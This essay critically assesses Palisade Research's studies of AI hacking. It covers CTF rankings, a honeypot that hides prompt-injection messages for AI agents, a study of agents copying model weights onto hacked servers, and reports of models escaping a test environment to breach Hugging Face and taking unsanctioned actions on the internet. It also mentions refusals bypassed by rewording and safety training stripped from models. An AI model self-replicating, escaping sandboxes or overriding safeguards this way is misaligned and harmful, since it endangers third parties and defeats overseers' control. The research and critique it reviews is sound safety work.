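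The assumed shape of the curve is another source of error. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 software tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Hacking puzzles may behave differently, but with at most 62 puzzles and unreliable times, Palisade's one-hour figure is best read as anywhere from minutes to several hours.

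### GPT-5 in elite contests

Later in 2025, Palisade entered GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, in three harder contests that attract leading international teams (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, *GPT-5 at CTFs*, 2025).

| Contest | GPT-5's place | Active teams | Share of teams it finished ahead of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF qualifier | 25th | 368 | 93% |
| CorCTF | 49th | 474 | 90% |
| snakeCTF qualifier | 43rd | 518 | 92% |

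The organizers wrote new puzzles for these events and hadn't published them beforehand, so GPT-5 couldn't have memorized the flags. Palisade's staff used a much simpler setup than a custom agent. They pasted each puzzle into ChatGPT with a short prompt, or ran it through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When ChatGPT produced a wrong solution, they gave it the error message and it fixed the problem.

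One of the puzzles, Empties, gives a sense of the level. The player gets 19 signed messages and the source code of the signing scheme, and has to recover the secret key, a string of 21,481 bits. The scheme mixes the key with a fingerprint (or hash) of each message, then flips some of the resulting bits at random to hide the key:

signature = noise ⊕ (key ⊛ hash)

Here ⊕ flips a bit wherever the noise is 1, and ⊛ is cyclic convolution, which adds up shifted copies of the key, one for each 1 in the hash. Each hash has 40 ones, so every bit of the key affects 40 places in each signature, or 760 places across the 19 messages.

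GPT-5's attack treats these 760 signature bits as votes on the value of the key bit. The scheme's noise, together with interference from the rest of the key, flips the votes about 42% of the time, rather than half the time, which would make them useless. A key bit of 0 gets about 319 votes for 1 on average, and a key bit of 1 gets about 441. If the votes are roughly independent, each count has a standard deviation of about 14, so the two cases rarely overlap and the attacker can recover the key.

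GPT-5 Pro, the stronger version of the model, solved Empties in 35 minutes with two requests. Only 32 of the 368 teams solved it. Reworr and colleagues give a median human time of nearly six hours, but they count from when the organizers published the puzzle, so the figure includes time spent sleeping and working on other puzzles. The fastest team took 25 minutes.

This is impressive work, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that AI "outperforms 93% of human experts". The 93% refers to teams, and a team only had to solve one puzzle to be included. Some of those teams were among the best in the world, but others could have been students at their first serious contest. The paper's second version, released eight days after the first with proofreading edits, keeps the "human experts" wording.

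Reworr and colleagues also point out that GPT-5 finished the ASIS qualifier between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. The seventh-ranked team, TheHackersCrew, came 26th. A former member writes in *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) that they consistently placed well within the top ten of prestigious contests with the team until the end of 2025. So 26th was a bad result for TheHackersCrew, perhaps because few of its members played, and GPT-5's finish just ahead of it doesn't show that GPT-5 could match the team at its best.

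GPT-5 finished ahead of about nine in ten active teams, with light help from a person who passed messages back and forth, but it solved only ten puzzles across all three contests. That was still a large change from April 2025, when Anthropic entered Claude in two of the hardest contests, PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, and it solved nothing in either. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing. Because the contests and models were different, the results can't show how fast AI was improving.

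GPT-5 looked weaker in OpenAI's own tests. On more than 100 public CTF puzzles, gpt-5-thinking did about as well as o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking failed all five of OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, found that it solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

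These findings are compatible with Palisade's. A model can fail most hard puzzles and still beat 90% of teams, because most teams fail them too. Also, GPT-5 Pro produced the three solutions that Reworr and colleagues describe in detail, with a person on hand to report errors. Palisade didn't enter o3 in the same contests, so its results can't contradict OpenAI's finding that the two models were about equal.

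OpenAI did acknowledge that its results "likely represent lower bounds", because a better harness could raise them. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) offers some support for that. XBOW sells an automated hacking system, and when it switched the system from a mix of Anthropic and Google models to GPT-5, the success rate on an internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. The harness stayed the same, so the comparison doesn't measure how much it added, but the result suggests that GPT-5 had improved in ways that OpenAI's tests didn't pick up.

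### When the human teams use AI too

All of these rankings compare AI agents with teams presumed to be human, which was already doubtful in 2025. A security consultant who played in that year's BSidesSF contest in San Francisco saw ChatGPT open on almost half the players' screens, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026). Reworr and colleagues estimated that at least a quarter of participants at another event used AI. Some of the teams that GPT-5 beat had probably asked GPT-5 for help, so it would probably have ranked higher against unaided people.

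The problem was much worse by 2026, when an AI agent's rank in a contest like BSidesSF mostly compared it with other AI agents. Sixteen teams solved every puzzle at BSidesSF that year, though only one had come close in 2025, and the top ten had fully automated their play. The consultant, who had finished fifth in 2025 playing alone, estimated that the same skill without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026.

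Tang and colleagues recorded 2,299 messages between contestants and an AI assistant during their university contest. Many teams had planned to work alongside the assistant, but under time pressure they began giving it whole puzzles. Contestants often held the AI back by writing poor prompts or leaving out details it needed. The best autonomous agent would have placed second overall, at a cost of $96 in model fees.

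Banning AI from competitions is difficult, as one of the organizers of RITSEC CTF 2026 describes on sylvie.fyi (2026). The organizers banned it, wrote puzzles that would slow down a competent person but not a model, and asked suspiciously fast teams to explain their solutions. Their best clue was when teams submitted plausible flags that a model had made up. They disqualified more than 100 of about 800 teams, though they closely checked only those near the top. Of the world's top 50 teams, 36 played and only 8 were not disqualified. One disqualified entry came from Anthropic staff, and the company responded by promising new safeguards.

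The hardest contests stayed difficult for AI longer. Include Security reported in 2026 that AI on its own still couldn't solve most of the puzzles at events such as DEF CON. In ordinary open contests, an AI's percentile no longer shows how it compares with people. Researchers who want a human baseline now have to recruit people and watch them work without AI, which costs far more than reading a public scoreboard.

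## From contest results to real attacks and policy proposals

Palisade wants governments to act on its hacking studies. But every contest puzzle has a solution, and nobody tries to throw the player out, so finding flags is not the same as breaking into a company. Palisade's case for government action appears across several documents and goes roughly like this:

1. Official tests understate what AI models can do.
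2. Skill in contests carries over to real attacks.
3. Governments find out about new hacking abilities too late to prepare for them.
4. So governments should fund continuous testing by outside teams and restrict the release of open-weight models.

GPT-4o solved 26 InterCode-CTF puzzles in one harness and 71 in another, which is good evidence that tests can understate a model's ability. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov use a weaker comparison, between an old score of 40% and Palisade's 92%. They attribute both scores to GPT-4o, but the 40% came from GPT-4 in 2023. It is much less certain that contest skill carries over to real attacks.

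### What Palisade asks for

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a plan to make developers of the most powerful models report to the US government. The reports would cover development work, cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

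Palisade Research responded in October 2024 with five suggestions. It proposed that employees have a protected or anonymous way to raise concerns, and that officials interview staff every quarter. It also proposed that companies forecast when they or others will develop dangerous capabilities, fill in a short summary that non-experts can read, and tell the bureau within five days about any major improvement with immediate consequences for national defense.

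These suggestions would help the government learn what companies already know. The 2025 papers recommend that others do more testing. Petrov and Volkov want agencies to spend modest sums on prizes and coordination for AI tracks, and they think the tracks may need little or no public money once they are popular.

In November, Reworr and colleagues called for permanent teams that test the leading models directly and share what they learn with AI companies, safety institutes and universities. They would rather governments fund these teams than build their own frontier models or hacking tools. They also want restrictions on open-weight releases, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

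In the same paper, Palisade concedes that AI "cannot yet conduct full cyber operations autonomously" and needs human guidance to link separate break-ins into a campaign. So in late 2025, even Palisade didn't think that contest skill carried over completely to real attacks.

### Palisade's demonstrations outside contests

Palisade looked for AI attackers on the real internet before it published any contest results. For *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024), the team set up decoy servers, or honeypots, with hidden messages that asked any AI model reading them to enter an unusual command. An ordinary attack script would ignore the messages, and a person would need several seconds to read them, so a quick, correct reply suggests a language model. In the team's own tests, GPT-4o agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

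Over about three months, the honeypots recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents, or roughly one in a million. Reworr and Volkov suspect that one of the eight was a person who went along with the message, because the attacker often took more than ten seconds between commands. But the honeypots would have missed any agent that ignored the message or attacked a different kind of service. Researchers have since built attack agents that skip suspected honeypots, according to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks. The count suggests that AI attackers were rare on this kind of server at the time, but it doesn't show whether they could have succeeded against a real one.

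Two demonstrations from September 2025 came closer to real attacks. Palisade Research reports that in one, OpenAI's o3 broke into three connected machines on a simulated company network and took sensitive data from the best protected one, without human help. The agent had to keep going from one machine to the next, whereas a CTF puzzle usually ends at the first success. But most companies have far more than three machines, and one successful breach can't show how often the agent would succeed.

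Palisade Research's *Hacking Cable* deals with what happens after a break-in. Once the USB cable has installed its AI agent, the agent explores the computer, copies data out and spreads to other machines. One engineer built the cable in a week, and each use costs less than a dollar. Palisade argues that attackers can now automate work that used to slow human teams down. Someone has to plug the cable in first, so it doesn't show that AI can break in. Palisade adds that APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, already uses similar AI tools. That would be better evidence of real-world use than the cable.

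### The self-replication study

In May 2026 Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into a server, find login details and install a working copy of an AI model there. A run succeeded if the copy answered a request. Earlier work had tested parts of this process separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) found that models could do many of the parts but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

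| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |

The headline figures of 81% and 33% exclude refusals. This is reasonable for measuring ability, especially since the Qwen models refused inconsistently and the team could get around their refusals by rewording the request. But GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so 33% overstates how often it did what Palisade asked.

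The rise from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, within a year, attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the researchers connect it to progress in both hacking and coding. The detailed results support only the link to coding. Hacking had almost no room to improve on these servers, since Opus 4 took full control in all 36 of its runs and Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36. Opus 4 mostly failed afterwards, when it had to move about 119 gigabytes of model files and get them running.

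Palisade also tested whether the copies could carry on the attack. Qwen3.6-27B, given one prompt, spread from a machine in Canada to others in the US, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. In a more controlled experiment with the larger Qwen model, the success rates on three successive servers were 19%, 9% and 6%, leaving out refusals. With a single try at each, the chance of getting through all three would be

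0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. An agent that could keep trying would do much better, so the chain across four countries shows that the process can work but not that it is reliable.

The servers were also unusually easy targets. Palisade planted one simple weakness in each and left out defenses such as intrusion detection. Each server stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The prompt named the target and told the agent to replicate, so the study doesn't test whether an AI system would find a victim or try to copy itself unprompted. A real target would also need powerful graphics processors, which few machines on the internet have. Palisade thinks finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the lab.

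The term "self-replication" overstates the results for Claude and GPT. These models can't access their own weights, which are stored on their companies' servers, so they installed Qwen instead. Opus 4.6 would have to steal its weights from Anthropic before it could copy itself.

Palisade built a public simulator from the results, in which Opus makes 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The number of copies would have to double about every 53 minutes, which is plausible only if each copy is about as capable as Opus. The copies in the experiment were Qwen models, which succeed much less often than Opus. The simulator also assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and Palisade calls the simulator's result an upper limit.

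Palisade's director, Ladish, has been less cautious. In *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Landymore quotes him telling The Guardian that "we're rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The study leaves out several of the steps this would take, including stealing the weights.

Outside experts were more skeptical. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the attack as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called it "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that spreads itself between computers), though he thought the rate of improvement was new. The experts also expected moving such large files around a monitored network to attract attention.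 Watkins said criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks are a more realistic near-term concern than a model moving freely around the internet.

Palisade accepts that strong defenses would stop most attempts today, but expects the barriers to fall as models become smaller and better at hacking. It also replies that large file transfers are normal at companies that work with AI, and that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder. The ten-day figure is not a very good answer, because it covers intrusions in general, and many intruders never move anything like 119 gigabytes. There is less disagreement about criminals than it seems, since Palisade treats deliberate use by people as one of the two main threats in its paper.

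### Outside evidence from 2026

In June 2026 RAND, a US policy research organization, published evidence that hacking with AI no longer takes much expertise. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused CTF challenges from an earlier study of people working with AI chatbots. Those participants, some of whom had a security background, had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, but they almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, though someone occasionally had to deal with a program that had stopped responding.

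RAND's result is strong evidence that non-specialists can also get this performance from AI. But the targets were passive CTF machines, so the result doesn't show how the same agents would do on a real network.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) comes closer to answering that. Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and did not deliberately leave a way in, whereas Palisade did so with its servers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. Both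 Astra models tested their own ideas about the network and built tools as they went, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

This greatly weakens the objection that AI succeeds only against weaknesses that testers planted. It also makes Palisade's 2025 remark that AI needs human guidance to link break-ins together look outdated.

The test was still easier than a real attack in some ways, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A setup error let the models reach more internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network had automated security controls, but nobody was monitoring it or responding to the attack. AISI therefore can't tell whether the models would have avoided detection, kept their access or done real damage.

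Attacks on real systems also weaken the objection that agents need a human to choose their targets. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a campaign in which an AI agent chose its own targets. Researchers at Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, watched the agent do hundreds of hours' worth of target analysis in minutes.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and compromised parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the models were running without the safeguards it uses in deployment. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible.

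The most important objection to treating test results as forecasts of real attacks is now that the tests lack active defenders. Some evidence suggests that AI is improving more slowly at hiding than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, found that the model averaged 100% on tests of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests of evading detection, it scored 52%, up from 51%. Irregular considers GPT-6 Astra a meaningful risk to real systems but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

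Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. They acknowledge that such tests would cost much more and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

### Whether the proposals follow

Continuous testing is the easiest of Palisade's proposals to defend, because results go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time they were tested on it.

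The British government, at least, may also know more than Palisade's argument suggests. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release and with its safeguards off. Teams in an open contest would normally get only the released model with its safeguards on, so a contest can't replace this kind of testing. But AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models.

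More testing also brings risks. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's account of its cyber tests that July, in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times across 122 attempts. Those actions failed, and AISI knows of no harm, but they show that even a government's specialist testers can lose control of an agent.

Test results also matter only if someone acts on them. According to Thesis9, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest level of cybersecurity risk and gives only approved users a more permissive version. Self-replication gets less attention. Palisade Research points out that Anthropic has dropped it from the abilities that trigger a stricter level of safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

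Bounties could do harm by paying people to build attack tools that later spread. The March 2025 contests probably did little such harm, because Petrov and Volkov published only brief descriptions of the agents, and ordinary Claude Code had tied with the best specialist agent in one of the contests. If a commercial tool already does that well, a leaked harness gives attackers little new, but a bounty also has less hidden ability to uncover. The risk would be greater with prizes for something like evading detection, where a new method could be valuable to criminals. Organizers could reduce it by publishing results without the code. Palisade did release the code and prompts for its self-replication study.

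Sperisen and colleagues also warn that offense-only tests leave out how AI helps defenders. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can then fix it. Reworr and colleagues cite a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in widely used software. They present it as a sign of advancing attack capabilities, but the contest was about defense, and the systems also fixed 11 of the flaws without human help.

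Offense-only tests are still a fair way to decide whether a model needs safeguards, but they don't predict well how much damage it will cause. Palisade's studies measure only attackers, so its warning that hacking agents will "destabilize the security landscape" also needs evidence about defenders.

Of Palisade's policy proposals, restricting open-weight models is the least supported by the results Palisade first offered for it. The November 2025 paper tested only GPT-5, which is closed. Its results support limits on open models only if those models will soon catch up, which the paper doesn't test. The self-replication study is more relevant because the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, with both succeeding in 33% of runs. But the two models used different harnesses, and with so few runs, either model's true success rate could be from about 20% to nearly 50%. Opus 4.6 did much better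 than both.

A better argument is that nobody can enforce safeguards on an open model. Palisade Research removed the safety training from the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3 in one minute and from the larger one in 30 minutes, on a single graphics processor. It also removed GPT-4o's safeguards through further training, so closed models are vulnerable too. But OpenAI can stop offering that training or ban a customer, while Meta can't take back a model someone has already downloaded.

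Restrictions would also have drawbacks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that even reporting requirements could stifle open-source AI. Defenders use open models too. When Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyze the July intrusion with a closed model, its safeguards blocked them and they had to use an open one, according to *HF hack cartoon*, an illustrated account of the breach. American restrictions also might not have kept attackers from getting the Qwen models, because Alibaba, a Chinese company, makes them.
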